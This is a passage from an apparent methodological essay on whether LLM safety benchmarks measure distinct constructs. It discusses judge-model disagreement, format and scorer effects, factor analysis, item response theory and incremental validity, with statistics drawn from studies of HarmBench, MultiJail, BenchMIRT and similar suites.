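The study also found that when the prompts changed, unsafe rates varied least with JailbreakBench's scorer (an average standard deviation of 0.056) and most with StrongREJECT's (0.142). The researchers attribute the low variation to JailbreakBench's strict requirement for specific harmful details. That may be right, but its scorer also gives low unsafe rates, which leave less room for variation.

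#### Categories of harm

The researchers also built a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with categories of harm as the constructs and benchmarks as the methods. It extends the earlier comparison for fraud to all ten categories.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
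| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories meet Campbell and Fiske's standard. With 13 models, the differences of up to 0.03 in the first seven rows are too small to mean much. The correlations in both columns are probably high in large part because the abliterated models tend to fail in every category. The differences are larger in the last three rows. For example, a model's privacy score predicts its other scores on the same benchmark much better than it predicts its privacy score on another benchmark.

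The study matched categories by name, so some of this disagreement could come from prompts that cover different aspects of privacy. But the scorers also rate identical answers differently. The researchers read the prompts that caused the most disagreement and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others require usable instructions. A new privacy benchmark with a low correlation to an older one may differ from it only in what its scorer counts as unsafe.

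### When changing the judge matters

Two judge models can disagree about individual answers and still rank models alike. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using a tool in which an auditor model questions the model being tested and another model acts as judge. They used eight Norwegian scenarios, repeating each combination of models ten times. The identity of the tested model had the largest effect on scores (partial η² of 0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). Partial η² is the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' contributions, so the figures needn't add up to 1.

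Gautam and colleagues concluded that judges differed mostly in how severely they rated failures overall, and that this difference largely cancels out when comparing two models. Changing the auditor, however, altered the comparisons themselves. They didn't measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels out, and their sample included abliterated models, which makes the differences between tested models unusually large. Their smallest judge rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes, so a judge that ranks models correctly can still be unsuitable for finding dangerous answers.

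Judges are less dependable when the standard for a safe answer is unclear. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess GPT-4o mini's answers to 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and to 56 questions about overt harms such as violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers in the first group unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges labeled far fewer of them unsafe.

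Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the questions and answers into five languages, which shouldn't change the verdicts. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Four of the six judges had an alpha of at least 0.75 for safety verdicts on overt harms, but none had an alpha above 0.58 on the advice and decision questions.

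The percentage of matching verdicts would not have revealed this. Command A's safety verdicts on those questions matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. If a judge labels 99% of answers safe in each of two languages, its verdicts will match 98% of the time by chance (0.99² + 0.01²). A benchmark paper that reports 95% agreement between its judge and human graders should therefore also report a measure that corrects for chance. The study can't show whether the judges would rank models differently, because all the answers came from one model.

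### Format and construct as rival explanations

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a construct or when they share a format. They used their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks because each of these groups contains more than one format. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair's rankings of models from whether the pair shared a construct and whether it shared a format.

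With three formats (multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared construct. With only two formats (judge-scored and all others), the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct coefficient fell to −0.058, so sharing a construct no longer predicted a higher correlation.

This is a reason for caution when comparing a judge-scored benchmark with a multiple-choice one, but it doesn't show that format generally matters more than construct. Two of the three constructs were reasoning and comprehension, which can't be distinguished by how models rank on them, so construct was unlikely to predict much. Refusal benchmarks also tend to use judges, so the apparent effect of judge scoring in this sample may partly be an effect of measuring refusal.

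The multiple-choice version of SGBench tests refusal, but it ranks models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like judge-scored refusal benchmarks. A method effect would produce this pattern, although choosing a safe option may also require different abilities from declining a request.

The bias benchmarks provide a better test, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If these benchmarks measured the two as separate constructs, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's race score. Desai and colleagues instead found that scores for different groups within a benchmark agreed more than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. A general tendency to avoid stereotypes could explain the agreement within each benchmark, but it would also make the benchmarks agree with one another.

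#### The same questions in two formats

Asking the same questions with and without answer options measures the effect of format more directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with 220 questions and five models. Removing the options raised the average score by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on a sycophancy benchmark, but lowered it by 9.2 on MMLU. Much of the models' ranking on the sycophancy benchmark stayed the same despite the large change in scores.

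| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% (1st) | 60.0% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% (2nd) | 75.0% (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% (3rd) | 48.6% (4th) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% (4th) | 53.6% (3rd) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% (5th) | 29.3% (5th) |

Four models swap places with a neighbour, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. If the two versions had different names, a reader could take the 0.80 as a sign that they measure slightly different things, even though the questions are the same. On the free-answer version of BBQ, every model scored between 97.5% and 100%, which leaves almost no differences to correlate with anything.

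Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers by matching letters and the free answers with a judge, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scorer. In a separate comparison on a benchmark of refusal and over-refusal, an older scorer that looked for refusal phrases agreed poorly with a judge model, with a kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.35. Two judge models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.86. Using the older scorer would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

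#### Cues and thresholds

Question formats can also reward models for things unrelated to safety. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined benchmarks in which a model judges whether a request is safe given a photograph. In the chat part of MSSBench, the unsafe photographs tend to be larger. A rule that labels an image unsafe if either side is longer than 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which equals or beats six of the seven commercial models they tested. They found no comparable clue to the label in the image files of the other benchmarks they checked, apart from one whose division into groups reveals the label.

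Benchmarks that require a "safe" or "unsafe" label also measure how readily a model answers "unsafe". Qwen3.5-2B gave a photograph taken on a railway track a 27% chance of being unsafe, and one taken from above a rail yard 9%. It rated the riskier photograph higher but labeled both safe, because both probabilities were below 50%. Two benchmarks that use such labels could correlate because some models answer "unsafe" more readily than others, even if the benchmarks cover unrelated hazards. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to the safe and unsafe cases in each matched pair, as Barrios and Barrios did, removes this effect.

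### Would the ranking survive other benchmarks and conditions?

Gringras's main experiment tested six models on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy benchmark and the one for refusal and over-refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. In one scaffold, the model could use simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

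Differences between benchmarks accounted for 15.1% of the variation in whether answers were safe, and differences between scaffolds accounted for 0.5%. As with the scorers, these figures mostly concern average scores. The more relevant figures for rankings are 1.5% for overall differences between models and 1.9% for changes in models' relative positions from one benchmark to another.

Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, partly, it seems, because the question format changed. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options rarely reached the steps that handled the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

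#### The generalizability coefficient

A generalizability coefficient estimates how far differences in models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. It extends the idea of reliability from a new set of items to a new set of conditions. In simplified form,

*G* = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

The variance between models is the variance of their average scores over all possible benchmarks and scaffolds. The error variance comes from changes in models' relative scores between these conditions, and it shrinks as researchers average over more conditions. A *G* of 1 means that other conditions would give the same differences between models, while a *G* of 0 means that the observed differences don't help predict the differences under other conditions.

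Gringras estimated the variance between models at about 0.00069 and *G* at 0.251, which implies an error variance of about 0.00206. If changes between benchmarks caused all the error, using 12 benchmarks instead of four would cut the error variance to a third, or 0.00069, and raise *G* to 0.50. Gringras projected a *G* of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

The 95% interval for *G* runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be useless or very reliable. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation covers only five models. Gemini 3 Pro was dropped because it has no sycophancy data. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites the study as finding near-zero generalizability. That matches the 0.00 that Gringras gets before excluding faulty records, not the current estimate, and the interval is too wide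 to support such a definite conclusion.

A low *G* is a good reason not to combine these benchmarks into one safety score. But it is weak evidence that each one measures something new, because the four differ in both what they are meant to measure and how they measure it. A low *G* could result from four separate safety traits or from one trait that the four formats distort in different ways.

### Swapping the scorers before claiming a new construct

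Before claiming that a new benchmark measures a new construct, an author should score the answers to an existing benchmark's prompts with the new scorer, and the answers to the new prompts with the existing scorer. Together with the original scores, this gives four sets of scores for each model. If the answers were saved, they only need to be scored again. For 53 models and 400 prompts, each swap requires rescoring 21,200 answers.

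The table shows two possible sets of results for a new benchmark that correlates at 0.45 with an older one. Each row compares the older benchmark in its original form with another combination.

| Compared with old prompts and old scorer | If the scorer causes the difference | If the prompts cause the difference |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, new scorer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Old prompts, new scorer | 0.50 | 0.90 |
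| New prompts, old scorer | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, models rank almost the same on the new prompts as on the old ones once both use the same scorer. The author may have built a better scorer, which would be useful, but other researchers could apply it to the old prompts without adopting the new benchmark. To show that the scorer is better, the author should ask people to grade a sample of the answers on which the two scorers disagree.

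In the right-hand column, the difference comes from the prompts. The author should check that the correlation between the two sets of prompts also stays low when the new scorer judges both. If it does, this is fairly strong evidence against a scoring artefact, because sharing a scorer usually raises correlations. The prompts could still differ in difficulty, length or reliability, so the earlier checks for noise still apply.

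A high correlation under a shared scorer is harder to interpret, because the two sets of prompts may measure the same construct or the scorer may make the same mistakes on both benchmarks. Adding a third scorer of a different type, or human grades for a random sample of answers, can help distinguish these two explanations.

The two rows that change only one component also need different corrections for noise. When two scorers judge the same answers, chance variation in those answers affects both sets of scores equally, so dividing by the usual reliabilities would overcorrect and could hide a real difference between the scorers. When the prompts change, the models write new answers, and the usual correction works better.

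The author can't swap scorers between a multiple-choice benchmark and one with free answers, but can rewrite some of the questions in the other format and run the models again, as Gringras did. Some questions won't make sense in the new format. In the MMLU sample, three of the 50 referred to answer options that were no longer there. Leaving them out reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 points when models answered directly, so those three questions accounted for nearly a third of the apparent format effect.

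## Counting the dimensions that a set of benchmarks measures

An author who has ruled out scoring effects may want to claim that a benchmark adds a new dimension to a whole suite. That claim requires an estimate of how many dimensions the suite already covers. Psychologists make such estimates with factor analysis, in which they look for a small number of unobserved properties, or factors, that could produce the correlations among many tests.

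### How factor analysis works

The method assumes that a model's score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of its levels on the factors, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here, *x* lists one model's standardised scores, *f* lists its factor levels and *e* lists the remainders. *L* is a table of weights, called loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor.

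Suppose two refusal benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a refusal factor, and two honesty benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on an honesty factor. All other loadings are zero. Benchmarks that share a factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so the refusal pair correlates at 0.72 and the honesty pair at 0.56. If the factors correlate at 0.3, the first refusal benchmark and the first honesty benchmark correlate at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22. With real data, researchers know only the correlations and use software to search for loadings that reproduce them.

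The refusal factor explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the first refusal benchmark. The other 19% is its unique variance. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.90, 10 of those 19 percentage points are noise, and the other 9 are stable differences between models that no other benchmark in the suite measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that principal component analysis, the method behind the capability score, doesn't separate out unique variance, so it treats each benchmark's noise and quirks as part of what the benchmarks have in common.

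#### Rotation

Different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations. Suppose several refusal benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2, several honesty benchmarks have the reverse, and the factors are uncorrelated. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, the refusal benchmarks have loadings of 0.57 on both factors, and the honesty benchmarks have loadings of 0.57 on one and −0.57 on the other. Two refusal benchmarks still have a correlation of 0.64 (0.57² + 0.57², allowing for rounding), and a refusal benchmark still has no correlation with an honesty benchmark.

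One rotation of the factors describes separate refusal and honesty traits. Another describes a general safety trait, on which every benchmark loads equally, and a second trait that separates refusal from honesty. We can't tell from the scores which description is right. Researchers usually choose the rotation in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, because it is easiest to interpret. Some rotation methods, such as oblimin, also allow the factors to correlate.

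#### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a component captures, in units of one benchmark's variance. The researcher generates many random datasets with the same numbers of models and benchmarks, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds most (usually 95%) of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

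The comparison matters because random data also produce large first eigenvalues. In Wang and colleagues' study of agent safety, the first component captured 48.7% of the variance, which could be mistaken for evidence of a general factor. But when they shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real relation between the benchmarks, the first eigenvalue still had a median of 1.71. When they used ranks instead of scores, the first component's share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis kept no factors. They therefore don't claim that their benchmarks share a safety factor.

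Fit indices measure how well a model with a given number of factors reproduces the correlations between benchmarks. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which all the benchmarks are unrelated, and the best score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, with a penalty for complexity, and the best score is 0. By the conventions Kearns cites, the fit is acceptable if the CFI is at least 0.90 and the RMSEA is at most 0.10, and excellent if they reach 0.95 and 0.06.

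### Adding a new benchmark to the analysis

To test a new benchmark, its author can fit the suite with and without it:

1. Fit the existing benchmarks alone and choose the number of factors.
2. Add the new benchmark, keep the same number of factors, and see how much of its variance they explain.
3. Compare the unexplained part with the benchmark's reliability.
4. Allow one more factor, and see whether parallel analysis keeps it and which benchmarks load on it.

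For example, if a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and the existing factors explain 30% of its variance, then 60% of its variance is stable and not explained by those factors.

That 60% could be a safety trait that the suite had missed, or an effect of the benchmark's scorer, its format or a few odd items. Factor analysis can't distinguish these if only one benchmark is involved. Suppose we give the new benchmark its own factor, unrelated to the others. A loading of 0.9 with a unique variance of 0.19 fits the data exactly as well as a loading of 0.5 with a unique variance of 0.75, because neither choice changes the benchmark's correlations with the other benchmarks. Leaving out the new factor and setting the unique variance to 1 fits just as well.

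Splitting the new benchmark into halves doesn't solve the problem, because the halves share a scorer and a format. Two separate benchmarks are better, but they give us only one correlation to estimate two loadings. A correlation of 0.56 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.93 and 0.60. With three benchmarks, we can calculate the loadings. If A and B correlate at 0.56, A and C at 0.48, and B and C at 0.42, the square of A's loading is 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The loadings of B and C are 0.7 and 0.6.

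An author who claims to have found a new dimension should therefore have at least three benchmarks that measure it, preferably with different formats and scorers. Some of them may already exist. If an older benchmark had a lot of stable variance that the other benchmarks in its suite couldn't explain, and the new benchmark correlates with that unexplained variance, the two together are much better evidence for a new dimension than either alone.

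### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues carried out the largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks so far, using the 134 models with complete scores on all eight of their benchmarks. They first estimated each model's trait level on each benchmark with a two-parameter item response model, rather than using percentages. The two-parameter version gives each item a discrimination value as well as the difficulty value used in the one-parameter version. Discrimination measures how sharply a model's chance of passing an item rises as its trait level crosses the item's difficulty.

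They then applied factor analysis with oblimin rotation to these trait levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The evidence against a single factor is strong. A one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the acceptable limit. An analysis of all 5,055 usable items, without estimating a trait for each benchmark first, also clearly favoured more than one dimension.

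The case for three factors over two is weaker. CFI rose from 0.88 with two to 0.97 with three, and the version of parallel analysis that matches the study's method kept three. But a variant based on principal components kept two, and so did the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, in the item-level analysis. RMSEA never indicated a close fit. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 adjustable values to reproduce them with, so a high CFI is not very surprising. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion.

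#### The scorers as a rival explanation

The names of the three factors describe the content of the benchmarks, but the factors match the scorers more closely.

| Benchmark | What the paper lists it as testing | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Judge model (fine-tuned) | Refusal strictness |
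| AHB | Refusal of harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Judge model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

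The five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests load on three different factors. The three scored by judge models load on one factor, the one scored by a classifier loads on another with TruthfulQA, and the one scored by string matching loads on a third with the only other benchmark that uses string matching. If content determined the factors, we would expect all five to load on the same one.

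There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs, so a perfect match between factors and scorers would be unlikely by chance. But this somewhat overstates the evidence, because the match depends on putting a classifier and a text-similarity measure in one category. They are different kinds of scorer, and it is tempting to group them once we have seen the factors. The match between string matching and the third factor doesn't depend on such a choice.

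A method effect is also plausible. If both string-matching scorers search for stock refusal phrases, a model that refuses in different words will score badly on both benchmarks, whatever the requests are about. Gringras found that a scorer of this kind agreed poorly with a judge model.

Differences between scorers probably don't explain all of these correlations. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so models that do well under judge models also tend to do well under string matching. We would also expect refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones to be opposed if models differ in how readily they refuse. The truthfulness factor is harder to defend because it rests mainly on a correlation of 0.52 between two benchmarks with different stated purposes. When the team collected answers from the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA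 items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer.

The paper doesn't discuss whether the scorers produced the factors, though it lists the scorers, describes judges in general as imperfect, and warns that the factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs". In an online post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they interpreted the factors based on the benchmarks' content and "eyeballed" the loading patterns.

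A direct test would be to rescore the models' answers to AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer with HarmBench's judge and repeat the factor analysis. This would require about 177,000 verdicts for the 134 models. If both benchmarks moved to the refusal factor, their earlier separation from it was due to the scorers. If they stayed where they are, the three factors would be much more credible.

### Dimensions within a single benchmark

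Another way to rule out differences between scorers is to look for dimensions within one benchmark, where every answer goes through the same scorer. This requires multidimensional item response theory, which applies the idea of factor analysis to single items. With two traits, the probability that a model passes an item is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *d*)),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's trait levels, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the item's loadings, and *d* sets how easy the item is. Suppose *d* is 0, model P has a reasoning level of 1 and a refusal level of 0, and model Q has the reverse. On an item with loadings of 2 for reasoning and 0 for refusal, P has an 88% chance of passing and Q has a 50% chance. If the item has a loading of 1 on both traits, each model has a 73% chance, because strength on one trait makes up for weakness on the other.

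#### HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. It used published results for 81 models on 398 items, all scored by the same two judge models. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers compared statistical models with one trait to a statistical model with a separate trait for each type of item, fitting each to 80% of the answers and using it to predict the rest.

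Stewart and colleagues measured accuracy by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what happened. The best version with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322, and the version with three had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven traits, one for each topic of harm, did almost exactly as well as the one with three. They therefore reject a single dimension but don't claim to know the right number.

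They also report a log-loss of 0.470 for a one-trait model in which discrimination varies between items. That figure probably reflects a fitting problem, because a simpler one-trait model that gives every item the same discrimination reached 0.330. Comparing against the 0.470 makes the case for several traits look stronger than it is.

Most of the separation comes from copyright. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlates with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mainly on whether a model has memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcomes by about one percentage point. The one-trait model in this comparison was also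 of the type that had fitted badly before, so the remaining gain may be only weak evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different traits.

The number of traits also affects comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single refusal score, the two groups still differed significantly on 13 items. When they matched models separately on each type of item, only one difference remained. Apparent differences between developers may therefore come partly from combining several traits in one score. Stewart and colleagues caution, however, that matching on narrower scores could also hide real differences.

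#### Jailbreaks in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached the opposite conclusion for MultiJail, a set of 315 jailbreak prompts, each in ten languages. They found that safety on this benchmark is mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refuse one category of harm generally refuse the others. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and they accepted a single dimension if the ratio exceeded 3. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

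This result conflicts less with the HarmBench study than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues' rule can show that one dimension dominates but not that it is the only one. Suppose half of a benchmark's many items measure one trait and half measure another, with equal loadings. If the traits correlate at *r*, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is approximately (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). Two traits that correlate at 0.785, like HarmBench's direct and contextual requests, would give a ratio of about 8.3, higher than MultiJail's. Two traits that correlate at only 0.5 would give a ratio of 3, which just reaches the threshold.

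The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 61 configurations Zhang and colleagues tested come from 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings. On their safety scale, two configurations of the same model differed by 0.044 on average, while configurations of different models with similar jailbreak rates differed by 0.465. The extra settings therefore add little independent information. GPT-5.2 alone scored all the answers for the main analysis, and any consistent bias in its scoring would strengthen the first dimension.

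The first component can explain a low percentage of the variance because answers are noisy, even if there is only one real dimension. In one simulation, the simulated models differed on only one trait. The first component captured 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

### How the choice of benchmarks affects the count

Factor analysis can find a dimension only if the benchmarks in the suite differ on it and at least two of them share it. Suppose a suite has ten refusal benchmarks and one honesty benchmark that is unrelated to them. The honesty benchmark contributes an eigenvalue of 1, which is no higher than the average eigenvalue in random data, so parallel analysis finds only refusal. If we add two more honesty benchmarks and all three correlate at 0.6, they contribute an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. With enough models, parallel analysis will now keep a second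 factor, even though the models haven't changed.

For the same reason, an author can create a dimension by accident. Three versions of one benchmark, with the same scorer and slightly different prompts, would correlate highly and form a factor of their own. Researchers should combine such versions before the analysis or include only one.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, illustrates how the choice of benchmarks affects the result. It applied multidimensional item response theory to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that measure general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Without information about which type of benchmark each question came from, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two.

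| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning dimension | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, so the minus signs in the last column don't mean that HarmBench rewards unsafe behaviour. The size of a correlation matters more than its sign. WMDP correlates at −0.89 with the reasoning dimension, almost the same as Ren and colleagues found for its biology questions in 2024. Its correlation with the safety dimension is only 0.21, which is not statistically significant. The reasoning dimension therefore accounts for 79% of the variation in WMDP scores (the square of the correlation),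 and the safety dimension for 4%.

"Safety" is probably too broad a name for the second dimension. Seven of the ten safety benchmarks test how models respond to harmful requests, jailbreaks or harmless requests that look harmful, and these correlate most strongly with it. The other three, ToxiGen, BBQ and WMDP, correlate most weakly. Ai2's suite has no dedicated honesty benchmark, so an analysis of it could hardly have produced a factor like the truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. Their suite has no general ability benchmarks, so it couldn't reveal a reasoning factor. The two studies could therefore disagree about the dimensions of safety even if each describes its own data correctly.

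Question format is a possible rival explanation here too, because BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, like MMLU-Pro and GPQA. But it can't be the whole explanation, because MATH requires models to write out an answer and still correlates mainly with reasoning. Within HarmBench, the copyright requests were much less closely related to the safety dimension than the direct and contextual ones. This agrees with Stewart and colleagues' results from a different set of models.

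Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The models it studied all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could also change the result. The two dimensions help predict individual answers. Predictions that used them were right for 79% of held-out questions, compared with 70% for predictions that used only each model's average score on the benchmark.

### What studies of ability benchmarks found

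Researchers applied factor analysis to general ability benchmarks several years earlier, and their counts vary just as much.

| Study | Tests | Models | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 language tasks | 29 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning | 591 | One general and one narrower |
| Kearns | 19 parts of BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 4,395 | Five |
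| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 ability benchmarks | 156 | One |

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Factors can explain a high percentage of the variance without reproducing the correlations well.

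The way tasks are scored may also have affected their factors. Three of the four tasks that define the language modelling factor measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, in bits per byte. Most of the other tasks score answers. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to do worse on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on reasoning (0.44). This may be a real difference in ability, but instruction tuning could also make models worse at predicting ordinary text without making them worse at using language.

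Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, many of them slight variations on one another. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering method, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then removed models with the same number of parameters and very similar names, which left 591. A general factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variance, and a narrower factor covered specialised knowledge and reading. Results were similar in larger samples with less strict removal of duplicates.

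More recent studies also differ on the number of dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selected four dimensions for a different set of benchmarks, using a method that also accounts for model size and family.

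#### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly every task, so factor analysis may combine these improvements into a single factor that looks like a general ability. In a standard five-factor analysis of BBH, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A curve based on parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

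Kearns's remedy adds model size as an outside variable that influences all the factors. It also transforms the scores so that equal steps in ability have smaller effects near the bottom and top of the scale, where scores can't fall below the guessing rate or rise above 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

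However, Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about model size. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the version that included size, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, not the addition of size. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors.

Other results in the thesis suggest that model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, so a single component still captured about half of the variance. Models of the same size can differ in their training data, training methods and age, and any of these could affect scores on many tasks.

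Adding size improved the measures that balance fit against complexity, although CFI and RMSEA were slightly better without it. Kearns also tested whether the new factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The factors' average error was lower than that of principal components (1.16 versus 1.47), and they did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

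Kearns's concern also applies to safety benchmarks. Developers often don't publish the size of their models, so a capability score is usually more practical. An author can subtract its effect from every benchmark's scores and repeat the factor analysis. If a new benchmark's factor disappears, the benchmarks on it may have had little in common besides capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not run this check, so capability could account for some of the agreement within their three factors.

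## Testing whether the benchmark improves prediction of an outside outcome

A new benchmark can measure something existing benchmarks do not without helping anyone predict how models will behave after release. To test for incremental validity, a researcher picks an outside outcome, such as how often each model helps users commit fraud, and checks whether adding the new benchmark to the existing ones improves predictions of that outcome.

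### Hierarchical regression

The usual method is hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in an order that the researcher fixes in advance:

1. Measure the outcome for every model in the score matrix.
2. Predict the outcome from information that is already available, such as capability scores and existing safety benchmarks. Record the share of its variance that they explain.
3. Add the new benchmark and fit the regression again.
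4. Subtract the first share from the second to get the gain in explained variance.

With one old benchmark and one new one, three correlations are enough to calculate the gain. Let *r*₁ be the old benchmark's correlation with the outcome, *r*₂ the new benchmark's correlation with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ the correlation between the benchmarks. The semipartial correlation is the correlation of the outcome with the part of the new benchmark that the old one doesn't explain:

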